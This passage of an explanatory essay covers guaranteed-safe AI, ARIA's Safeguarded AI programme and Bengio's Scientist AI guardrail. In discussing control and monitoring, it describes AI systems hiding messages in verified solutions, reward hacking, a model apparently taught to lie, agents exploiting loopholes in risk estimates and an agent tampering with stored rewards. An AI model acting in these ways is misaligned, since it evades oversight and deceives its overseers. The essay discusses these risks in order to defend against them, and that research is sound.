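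This largely answers the point about starting conditions. Predicting next week's exact pressure would require exact data about today, but guaranteeing that it stays below 10 requires only limits on today's values. The reply is less convincing about complexity, because somebody has to know a limit that is both true and useful. Ammann's example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose makers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved how far the springs' behaviour could differ from the rubber's.

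For DNA, Ammann proposes a checker that wouldn't need to simulate the body. It would compare each protein that a virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The rule is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that biology was anywhere near ready for such guarantees, and spoke of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's rule also wouldn't catch a danger Dickson had pointed out, that DNA can do harm without coming from a virus, for instance if somebody inserts it directly into human cells.

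Omohundro wrote in the comments that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would supply a list of permitted DNA sequences, and had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. They assumed the proof would cover only the machine's refusal to make anything else. That is much easier to prove, and would be valuable if an AI tried to order a pathogen. But the board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and a laboratory that invents a new one has to wait for the board to add it. Dalrymple and colleagues had described a more ambitious goal, a limit on the risk of harmful applications.

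Ammann also denies that guaranteed-safe AI has to mean certainty, since the 2024 definition accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair answer to Dickson's argument against failure rates of zero. Dickson took the idea of a zero failure rate mainly from Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, which describes AI as unable to do what is provably impossible. But Ammann's distinction doesn't answer Dickson's further objection that a machine which makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not very reassuring.

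A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and, if the model is wrong, hand over to a simpler, more cautious controller. The verifier then only has to prove that for the next couple of steps the more capable controller will keep the system in a state from which the cautious one can recover, rather than that it will be safe forever. In the tank, a monitor that detected the disturbance adding 0.7 at a pressure of 6 could stop the AI before anything went wrong. But if the first large disturbance came when the pressure was already near the limit, the monitor would detect it too late.

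Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitors but thought that including them revealed doubt about the guarantee, since nobody who believed in it would need a monitor. That seems too harsh. The guarantee holds if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't, just as the seL4 team tests the hardware it assumed to be correct. His complaint is stronger against the word "guaranteed", which suggests to most people that no such check is necessary. One commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI called the name a misnomer for much the same reason.

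Another worry is that an AI could hide a message or a dangerous side effect in a solution that passes the check. If 1,024 valve settings are all provably safe, the AI can send 10 bits of information each time it chooses one. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification. Then the AI can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one acceptable solution, so engineers would more often have to settle for Ammann's weaker version, which limits how much information the choice can carry.

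To check that a machine is the one a proof covers, Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic certificates that tie the proof to a particular system. These could show that a distant computer is running the certified program. They can't show that a pump or a vent works as modeled, so Dickson's demand for continuing inspections still seems right for physical equipment.

### Are narrow uses enough?

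Ammann's most important concession is that the approach has a limited scope. It suits subjects that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. It works much less well for problems that depend on what individual people do, and Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build a safe chatbot. Ammann argues that the uses it does suit would still justify serious investment. Verified software could prevent most cyberattacks, secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a criminal could do, and the same methods could produce many narrow applications that together serve a wide range of purposes.

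Ammann's argument about software has become stronger since it was made. At the time, the latest gain on miniF2F was from 26% to 63% in a year, and the results on Iris and the Lean tasks had not yet appeared. Those results mean that a well-funded team can now realistically aim to secure important software by proof, whether or not the same becomes possible for viruses and drones. They don't refute Dickson, who had already agreed that AI would probably help with proofs.

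Hatfield-Dodds replied that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Other commenters disagreed, because a company that can't stop thieves from copying its most capable model can't control how people use it. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood problems when asked whether the approach can work, and about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann's text lends some support to this complaint. It describes guaranteed-safe AI as a way to use systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone would write a cautious model of that. The commenter also asked what fraction of valuable work would be left if people used such systems only where they could verify the outputs.

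Narrow uses are enough to make the research worthwhile, but this is a smaller claim than Tegmark and Omohundro made in 2023, when they said that provably safe systems could counteract every risk on a long list of catastrophes. A verified power grid protects people from some of the things an unverified AI might do, but it doesn't make the AI itself safer.

### Errors in the specification

Even in narrow uses, somebody has to turn what people want into formal specifications, and AI is increasingly doing this too. The results so far are useful but still need checking. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the programs that had passed their checker and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. So roughly a quarter of these valid proofs proved something other than what people had meant. Much of the translation was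 from one formal language to another, which should be easier than starting from an engineer's description in English.

A specification can be too weak in ways that are easy to miss. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Bursuc and colleagues found models giving trivial solutions of this kind when the specification allowed them. A checker accepts such solutions because it tests only whether they meet the specification.

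Proof can expose some of these mistakes. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the project's original code was wrong. While they were building the benchmark, these proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can find requirements that contradict each other or the code, but not a requirement that nobody wrote down, because an incomplete specification is usually still consistent.

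Ammann hopes that AI can help there too, by looking for surprising consequences of a specification and showing them to people. For the tank, it might report that leaving the vent open forever satisfies every requirement. An engineer who knew what was in the tank would see the problem at once. This is probably the most promising way to use AI against this objection, but it works only if the AI finds the consequences that matter and a person recognises the problem. Ammann also recommends modest specifications, which list the states a system must avoid instead of trying to define everything people value. These are easier to get right, and outsiders can read them and raise objections.

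Robots are a good test of this progress because their programs have to work outside the computer. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems in which AI writes programs for robots, laboratories and industrial machinery. They conclude that writing the programs is becoming cheap, but getting trustworthy evidence about their effects is still expensive. One system that writes training environments for robots spends about $15 on language models in a full run. Testing whether the environments are any good then takes eight processors 24 hours.

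The judgements can also be wrong. In one study they cite, the best of 13 automatic judges scored 0.77 at telling whether a robot had done its task, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In another, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a condition for success that the instructions had left out or contradicted. For example, a robot might lift a coffee pot as asked but still fail because the pot also had to be upright on the burner, which the instructions didn't mention.

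AI has made it much easier to prove that a conclusion follows from a model, but Fetzer's argument never depended on how hard proofs are to produce. An AI can now prove in moments that the tank is safe if the disturbance never exceeds 0.5, but someone still has to measure the disturbance. The useful replies to Fetzer are still generous margins, monitoring, and keeping to equipment that people understand, all of which engineers already relied on in 1988.

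## What happened when the British government funded the idea?

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and then directed for almost three years. He wanted to show that people could use powerful AI under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to use it only that way. By late 2026 ARIA had given up on persuading the world, and most of its new funding for applications was going to proofs about security software.

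### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The original plan, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), centred on a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described this as an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Britain's grid operators, for example, have to keep its frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. If an AI agent proposed to shut down a power station and draw on batteries instead, the gatekeeper would pass the command on only with a proof that the frequency would stay in that range, or that the chance of leaving it was acceptably small.

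ARIA divided the work into three technical areas.

- Tools: mathematical languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and software for storing, checking and reviewing them. ARIA also sought social scientists to study how the public could help decide which risks are acceptable.
- Machine learning: a single grant of £18 million to a non-profit organisation, which would develop AI that could use these tools.
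- Applications: trials in industries such as energy, telecommunications and medicine.

ARIA started with the tools. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, whose leaders were to produce one shared, dissertation-length definition of the languages. They needed one because models of real systems combine several kinds of mathematics. A model of vaccine deliveries might use differential equations for the temperature inside a lorry and probabilities for whether the lorry is late, and a proof that the vaccine stays cold has to use both. Many of the projects therefore draw on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. By August 2026 ARIA had marked seven projects as closed and 15 as active. It offered another £14.2 million for the software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*.

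The applications work started in April 2025 with nine teams, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. This was useful preparation, but still far from a gatekeeper that controlled anything.

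### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning work

ARIA paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18 million, then opened the competition to anyone who applied by 1 October 2025. It never awarded the grant. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. He now thought that commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed to this during a call.

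Later results, such as the proofs of the Iris lemmas, support his forecast about proving. But the non-profit was also supposed to help specialists write world models, and there is much less evidence that commercial AI models can do that well. ARIA also wanted the winner to set an example in governance and security, and better models from AI companies don't replace that part of the plan.

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools with a wider range of uses. The original tools were mainly for proving things about controllers of physical equipment. The new ones would also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple hoped AI companies would use them in training as well. A model rewarded for passing tests can write a program that passes them and fails everywhere else. If the reward depends on a proof checker, the model earns it only when its program meets the specification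 in every case.

### From power grids to security software

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications work, in which teams would have put AI to use in physical systems such as grids. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few of them. In its explanation, ARIA said that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. Progress had since falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI is AI that people can use for both good and harmful purposes.)

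ARIA didn't explain why this hypothesis mattered so much, but the reason is probably commercial. A grid operator might take the trouble to write a world model and a specification if it had no other access to the most powerful models, but it has much less reason to if it can rent the same models through a chat window. "Falsified" may be too strong, though, because governments could still restrict access. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree to reserve the most capable models for vetted organisations.

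In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis with the same title as Dalrymple's, *Safeguarded AI*. She conceded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and replaced that aim with "societal resilience", or making society harder to damage. The programme would build its tools by the end of 2027 and try them first on cybersecurity.

Ammann expects the main users of the tools to be large numbers of AI agents working at once. She wants a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that other agents can build on the theorem without checking it again. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

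She also wants the tools to handle certificates, short pieces of mathematics that establish a fact about a system without tracing everything it might do. Suppose a fault pushes the grid's frequency 0.8 hertz off target, and engineers want to prove that the controller will bring it back to within 0.2 hertz. If they can show that the error always shrinks by at least 10% at each step, it must be within that limit after 14 steps, because 0.8 × 0.9¹⁴ is about 0.18. In a real grid the frequency can swing past its target, so the error may grow before it shrinks. Engineers then need another quantity that always shrinks and is small only when the error is small. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function, and it may be too hard to find by hand. Ammann suggests that AI could train a neural network to supply one, which a small trusted program could then check.

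ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for cybersecurity. It cites one AI model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and another that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ARIA argues that defenders can still win, because attackers succeed by making a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof confined the program to what they intended, attackers would have no such behavior to exploit.

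This holds only for attacks that work by sending data to a program. ARIA leaves out attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or pick up signals leaking from hardware. By the estimate it uses, the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the total cost. ARIA also acknowledges that a specification can be incomplete.

One of the targets ARIA suggested is the software that manages a private network running on WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. This software tells each device which others it may contact, and the specification is that only authorised devices can ever learn about or reach a given machine. A team would have to prove that no event can break this rule, including a new laptop joining, a key changing and an employee leaving. An employee's departure is easy to get wrong because their laptop may keep its old settings after they lose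 access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company gives identities to the right people. An impostor who was given an identity by the company could therefore get in even if the proof was valid.

Each team works in eight-week sprints, spending the first six weeks building and proving a component. An independent "red team", which can watch the whole process, then spends a week trying to break it. In the last week the builders study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA expected teams of two to four people to work for 10 to 15 months, with up to about £200,000 of computing per sprint. That is at most five person-years per team, a quarter of what the seL4 proof took, so the plan depends heavily on AI doing most of the proving.

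ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams, but by mid-October 2026 it had announced eight projects, with £22 million in total funding. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA kept the call open and planned to notify the next group of applicants of its decisions on 30 November. It has not yet reported on the programme's page how any of the new components performed against the red team, which will be the first real test of the new direction.

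### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in the spring of 2026 and became a technical adviser. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that once a safe method existed, international coordination would get every developer with a dangerous amount of computing power to use it or an equivalent. He still thinks the method would work technically, but he no longer thinks such coordination is feasible.

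Dalrymple's main reason is a Chinese project, reported by Reuters in late 2025, to end the country's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argued that even if the project fails, it gives China's leaders good enough reason to believe they can catch up that a mutual slowdown no longer makes sense. Time is also short. In 2022 he expected his plan to take five to ten years, which some people thought wildly optimistic. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had said 30 to 60. Dalrymple now thinks even five to ten years would be too late, because the method would have to be ready already.

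His 2022 plan, the Open Agency Architecture, rested on four hypotheses, none of which was about whether other developers would cooperate. The plan depended on their cooperation, and that assumption failed. Karnofsky's critics had raised the same problem about tool AI, arguing that a safer design protects nobody if competitors can ignore it. The technical hypotheses remain largely untested because ARIA changed course before anyone had built a gatekeeper.

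Even with full cooperation, the safe method would have worked only for a limited range of problems. Dalrymple would keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container and give it only problems with a single correct answer, a safeguard that Ammann had also proposed. To make the answer unique, people would write a ranked list of perhaps 50 criteria. For example, if two face mask designs tie on cost, weight and filtration, the smoother one wins, then the one with the more uniform curvature. The AI would have to prove that its design ranks first.

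He estimates that tasks people could specify in this way generate 5 to 12% of GDP, or £150 billion to £360 billion a year in an economy of £3 trillion, about the size of Britain's. He gave no calculation, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess. It may be too high even if people could specify all these tasks, because proving that no better design exists is usually much harder than finding a good one. He agrees that the range of tasks is restrictive, and most of the economy would have to do without such an AI or use it less safely.

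Dalrymple now expects both rogue AI and many AI systems with good values. He hopes the good systems will use formal tools to prove things to one another, form a coalition and keep the rogue ones from causing a catastrophe. In the interview he put the risk of doom below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022. DeepMind's Go programs had once worried him because they became extremely capable without learning anything about human values. But language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before being trained to pursue goals, and he thinks this gives them a good enough idea of what is right that they can improve on it themselves.

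His evidence is mostly his own conversations with models. For years he found no wisdom in their answers to his questions, but in 2025 some began to impress him. He admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. A model that had merely learned what thoughtful people approve of would probably impress him too, a point more or less conceded in the episode's AI-written introduction.

Gabriel Alfour disagreed sharply with Dalrymple in a dialogue about whether independent minds would converge on the same idea of good. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (January 2026), Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, was wary of basing unusual decisions on Dalrymple's theory of ethics, which has no practical track record. The theory involves minds elsewhere in a multiverse choosing which worlds to simulate. Vals also passed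 on an objection from people close to MIRI's views, who argue that human values depend on the path people take to them, so even a great many well-meaning AI systems might not produce a future that people would want. Dalrymple expects the different paths to converge.

He also told Vals that he does not want recognisably human institutions to keep control of the distant future. Someone who does want that would see some of the futures he considers good as disasters, so his low estimate for doom should not reassure them.

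The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, questioned the older plan too. He had never understood how anyone could trust a world model enough to rely on it, and suspected that it only moved the uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple answered, much as Ammann had answered Dickson, that the model would only have to support proofs of limits, for example that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He added that good scientific theories are simple and have held up in new situations, and that the physics of infrastructure is already well known. This is a good answer for the frequency of a power grid but a weaker one for a supply chain, where much depends on what buyers and suppliers decide.

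His new advice to AI companies is also in some tension with his old advice. In 2025 he wanted them to use proof checkers to train models. He now urges them to stop rewarding models for passing automatic checks, because he thinks such rewards taught OpenAI's o3 to lie. Both could be right if proof checkers are so hard to cheat that models don't learn bad habits from them, but that needs testing.

### A return to software verification

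Ammann argues for continuing on grounds that don't depend on Dalrymple's optimism. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. She cites one that rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job that would have taken an engineer between two and 17 weeks. Without better checking, she expects people to suffer security failures and to be afraid to adopt useful AI. She acknowledges that how much AI can help with the checking will depend partly on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

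The new programme looks a lot like HACMS, DARPA's helicopter project, which both Dalrymple and Ammann cite as evidence that the approach works. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. MIRI had interviewed her in 2014 for its research on AI safety. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* suggested that her appointment would raise questions about whether the agency would do more defence work, though ARIA said its mission would stay the same. She is unlikely to be the main reason for the turn to security, because in November 2025, before she took up the post, Dalrymple had already named a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration.

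In its choice of applications, ARIA has mostly returned to software verification as it stood before 2015. Its teams prove that programs meet written requirements, list the kinds of attack they leave out, and invite experts to try to break the result. AI now writes the proofs, and if the plan works, a small team will be able to verify more software. The project on containing AI agents comes closest to the original purpose, but seL4 also confined untrusted software when it isolated the helicopter's camera software.

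The tools are still more ambitious than anything in HACMS. Ammann wants them eventually to cover power grids, medical devices and climate models, and may open another call for applications in 2027. If that happens, ARIA could still test whether people can write world models good enough to support a safety guarantee. When Dalrymple gave his interview, the modelling work was nearly all theory, with nothing yet to try out.

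## How does Scientist AI work, and how does it differ from an oracle?

From the outside, Scientist AI looks like an oracle because it can only answer questions. Bengio and his co-authors say it differs in its training, which is meant to produce a system with no preferences about the consequences of its answers. They developed the design over three years, beginning with a blog post.

In May 2023, Bengio's *AI Scientists* proposed systems that would build theories and answer questions but would not act in the world. His reason, in a passage reproduced in *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, was that an AI system with any goal may adopt subgoals that its makers don't want and that could be dangerous. The proposal is similar in structure to tool AI, as a reader pointed out when reposting the essay the next day and recommending Gwern's essay as the best reply. Bengio next worked on the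 mathematics of how such a system could limit the risk of harm.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a guardrail could limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. If the committee averages its members' predictions, it may go wrong whenever the right member is in the minority. If it always adopts the most alarming prediction, it is safe, but a single alarmist can block every action. They propose adopting the most alarming prediction among the members who are still credible.

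In an invented example, a hospital's AI system proposes to combine two drugs, and there are four theories of how the drugs interact.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Predicted chance of serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 9.9% | 40% |
| D | 0.1% | 90% |

The average prediction is about 6%, so a guardrail that used the average and a 10% limit would allow the combination. The cautious guardrail first uses a number α to decide which theories are credible. It ranks them from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If α is 0.01, theory C qualifies, but theory D does not, because it would need a probability of 1% and has 0.1%. The guardrail then takes the highest prediction among the credible theories, which is C's 40%, and blocks the combination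 because that is over the limit.

The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm, if the true theory holds) ≤ the highest P(harm) among the credible theories,

for every action and at every moment, provided that α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory. If the hospital wants 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the four theories started out equally likely, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so 0.01 will do. The proof is short:

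1. Divide 1 by the probability of the true theory, and call the result W. New data can push W up or down, but on average W does not rise.
2. W is therefore like a share that nobody can expect to make money on. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise people could profit by buying it and waiting.
3. So with probability at least 95%, the probability of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of where it started, which here is 1.25%.
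4. All the probabilities together come to 100%, so no theory needs more than 1% to count as credible. The true theory is always on the list, and the highest prediction on the list can't be lower than its own.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data sampled independently from one source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the theory with the largest product, which is again C. This bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

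Both results assume that the true theory is among those under consideration and has a starting probability above zero. If it is missing, the theories closest to it will become the most probable as data accumulate, and a theory can predict most things well and still be wrong about harm. Both also assume that somebody can calculate the probabilities. To choose α, the hospital needs to know roughly how probable the true theory was at the start. With a billion equally likely theories, α would have to be so small that even very improbable theories counted as credible, and at least one of them would probably predict harm from almost any action. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same difficulty with its set of world models. Bengio and colleagues present their bound as a possible verifier for guaranteed-safe AI, with a world model that a machine learns from data.

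### The exploding bandit

They tested the bound on a small game in which an agent pulls one of ten levers at a time, up to 25 times. Each lever has up to ten features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features earn points. A lever gives an average of one point for each of its features on the list, with some random variation. But if a pull earns more than a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent is drawn to the levers that earn the most points, which are also the most dangerous. Its reward therefore conflicts with safety, as a company's profits can.

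Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists counts as a theory. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails. One averaged over the theories, another used the cautious bound with various values of α, and a third used the true list, which the others did not have.

In this game, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was that close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned very little. With middling values, the cautious guardrail did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding.

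Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Several of the researchers are at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio set up to develop Scientist AI. Their test is encouraging in one respect, because the bound overestimated the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But the game has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can work out the probabilities directly, and the test can't show whether a neural network could estimate them well enough when the theories are about medicine or politics. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with excessive caution and the possibility that an agent will learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

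### Which parts of agency the design limits

A guardrail with goals of its own would be of little use, so in the 2025 paper Bengio and colleagues asked how to build a capable system that is not an agent. They argue that the loss of control they fear requires an AI system to have all three of their properties (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness). Removing any one should prevent most of the danger. A self-driving car, for example, has a goal and can act on it, but its knowledge is mostly limited to driving.

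Scientist AI is designed to keep its intelligence while limiting its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning its ability to act on the world. Limiting one of these might be enough, but Bengio and colleagues want to limit both in case one limit falls short, because each property is a matter of degree.

In the Scientist AI proposal, goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such preference because, under its training, every question has a single best answer, which is the probability that follows from the data and the starting assumptions. It also keeps no memory between questions, so two people who ask the same thing get the same answer, and the system has nowhere to store a plan to continue the next day.

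Having a single best answer to each question also limits Scientist AI's affordances. A chatbot can reply to a question in countless ways, some more persuasive than others. Scientist AI returns a number, which perfect training would fully determine. Real training is never perfect, and its errors leave some room for choice. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to reduce these errors, whereas an agent that learns from reward may use the extra power to find better ways to cheat.

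In the 2025 design, one part of the system writes theories and another answers questions. They are separate because describing how something works, such as the rules of chess, often takes much less information than answering questions about it. A computer can use the rules of a game to generate any number of practice games. Bengio and colleagues hope to generate examples from theories about the world in the same way, and to train the question-answering part largely on them. This could greatly reduce the amount of real data needed, but a mistake in the theories would also appear in the examples.

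The system could also help to choose experiments, which people would then carry out. If two theories of a disease predict the same result for one blood test but different results for another, the second test is more informative. Ranking experiments this way is close to having a goal, because one way to get informative results is to interfere with the instruments. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and would ask the system about a hypothetical world in which such interference is impossible.

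All this would take years, so in the short term they also plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail for AI agents. In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that a main use for non-agentic systems is to monitor agents. The 2025 paper adds that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That will be hard to achieve if AI companies put most of their money into the agents.

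### One question, from web page to answer

By 2026 the question-answering part had become the Predictor, and a component called the Explainer had taken over much of the proposing of theories. The following example, which uses invented probabilities, shows how Bengio and colleagues intend the two to work together. Suppose somebody asks whether a herbal supplement prevents migraines.

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to turn claims in the training data into records of who made them and when. If the manufacturer's website says that the supplement prevents migraines, the system stores "The manufacturer's website stated in 2025: the supplement prevents migraines." This record is true even if the supplement doesn't work. A journal article about a successful trial becomes a similar record. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements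 are stored as facts. A language model trained on the original pages would just learn that people who write about the supplement tend to praise it.

Whether the supplement really works is a separate statement, and nobody has recorded the answer. Training requires the system to consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Another might be that the manufacturer wants to sell the product. If the supplement had a 10% chance of working to begin with, the evidence might change that as follows:

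- The manufacturer would advertise it with probability 95% if it worked and 90% if it didn't. The advertisement therefore tells the system very little, and the probability rises only to about 10.5%.
- A journal would report a successful trial with probability 80% if the supplement worked and 10% if it didn't. This is much better evidence, and raises the probability to about 48%.

The Predictor is a neural network that only approximates this calculation, and its first answer might be 70%. The Explainer can improve that answer by proposing other statements, such as "patients in the trial could tell whether they were taking the supplement". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 30%. It also estimates that the supplement has a 20% chance of working if the statement is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The revised answer is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 48%. A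 real system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. It could also show the statements to the user as reasons for its answer.

Before releasing the answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the user is to come to serious harm if the system answers and if it doesn't. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If answering raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.15%, the log-odds increase by 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase is small enough for the guardrail to release the answer. But if the user has mentioned a plan to replace their epilepsy medicine with the supplement, the risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, an increase of 1.39 in log-odds. The system then returns a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction.

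This rule has odd results because log-odds measure small risks in relative terms. The guardrail would release an answer that raises the risk from 20% to 28%, which adds only 0.44 to the log-odds, even though the answer would harm another eight people in every hundred. It would block an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because that adds 0.69. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum value for very small probabilities, which could correct the second case but not the first. A designer could also limit the absolute increase in risk.

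Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each add 0.4 to the log-odds and the effects accumulate, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 5%. Bengio and colleagues say that a working system would need a limit for the whole series of answers, and leave the details to future work. They also assume that not answering is the safe option, which is usually reasonable for a question about migraines but not when someone asks what to do about a suspected stroke.

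Of Bengio's four publications on the design, only the 2024 paper reports an experiment. The 2026 paper is theoretical and states what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. It suggests testing whether the system distinguishes "the supplement works" from "someone claimed that the supplement works", and whether its answer stays the same when researchers rephrase or translate the question. It also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data to see whether the model becomes safer and more accurate, although the final system would not start from such a model.

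### Solomonoff's predictor

Much of this design resembles Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The method uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

For example, after the sequence 0101010101, one surviving program might print 01 forever and another might print these ten digits and then only 1s. If the second program is 10 bits longer, its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller. If these were the only two programs, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be about 99.9%. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

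Bengio and colleagues take their preference for short theories from Solomonoff. His predictor also has no preferences about the world, so a goalless predictor existed in mathematics long before anyone wrote about oracle AI. Solomonoff's predictor differs from Scientist AI mainly in what it predicts. Given the text of the internet, it would predict what people will write next, including their mistakes and lies. It might infer that a claim is false, but it would output that only if it were the likely next sentence, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to report whether the claim is true.

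Solomonoff's method also ignores how long a program takes to run, which a real system can't do. In principle, one could use quantum physics to predict how a large molecule behaves, but the calculation would take far too long. Bengio and colleagues expect a system with limited computing power to rely on chemistry instead, and on biology for anything as large as a cell. Human scientists work the same way, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues expect people to be able to understand the system's theories.

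With Scientist AI, as with Solomonoff's method, one worry is that a theory could explain the data well and also contain an agent with hidden aims. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied that even 10 bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and that planning would use up computing power the system needs for accurate predictions. This answer is good if the agent is added to an already complete theory, but weaker if including the agent makes the theory shorter. Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

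### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined Solomonoff's way of weighting theories with ideas from the 2012 work on oracles. Michael Cohen later co-wrote all three Scientist AI papers. The 2019 design, BoMAI, is an agent on a computer in a sealed room. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time, but opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards in it to zero.

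BoMAI tries to get as much reward as it can in the current episode and ignores later ones. It could persuade the operator to go out and build it a bigger computer, but this would earn it no extra reward, because the episode is over and its rewards are fixed by the time the operator has left the room. For the same reason, power over the outside world wouldn't increase its reward.

Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and BoMAI might adopt the theory that its reward is the stored number, which somebody outside could change later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence exactly as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise theories for the memory they need during an episode. A theory that covers both the room and the outside world should need more memory, so a severe enough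 penalty should rule it out.

They prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but dangerous theories need more memory. As evidence, they looked at programs on a public leaderboard for simple games and control tasks, and found that the better ones used more memory in larger environments. But these programs are far simpler than a model of the world. The theorem also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it settles, and nobody could run BoMAI because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

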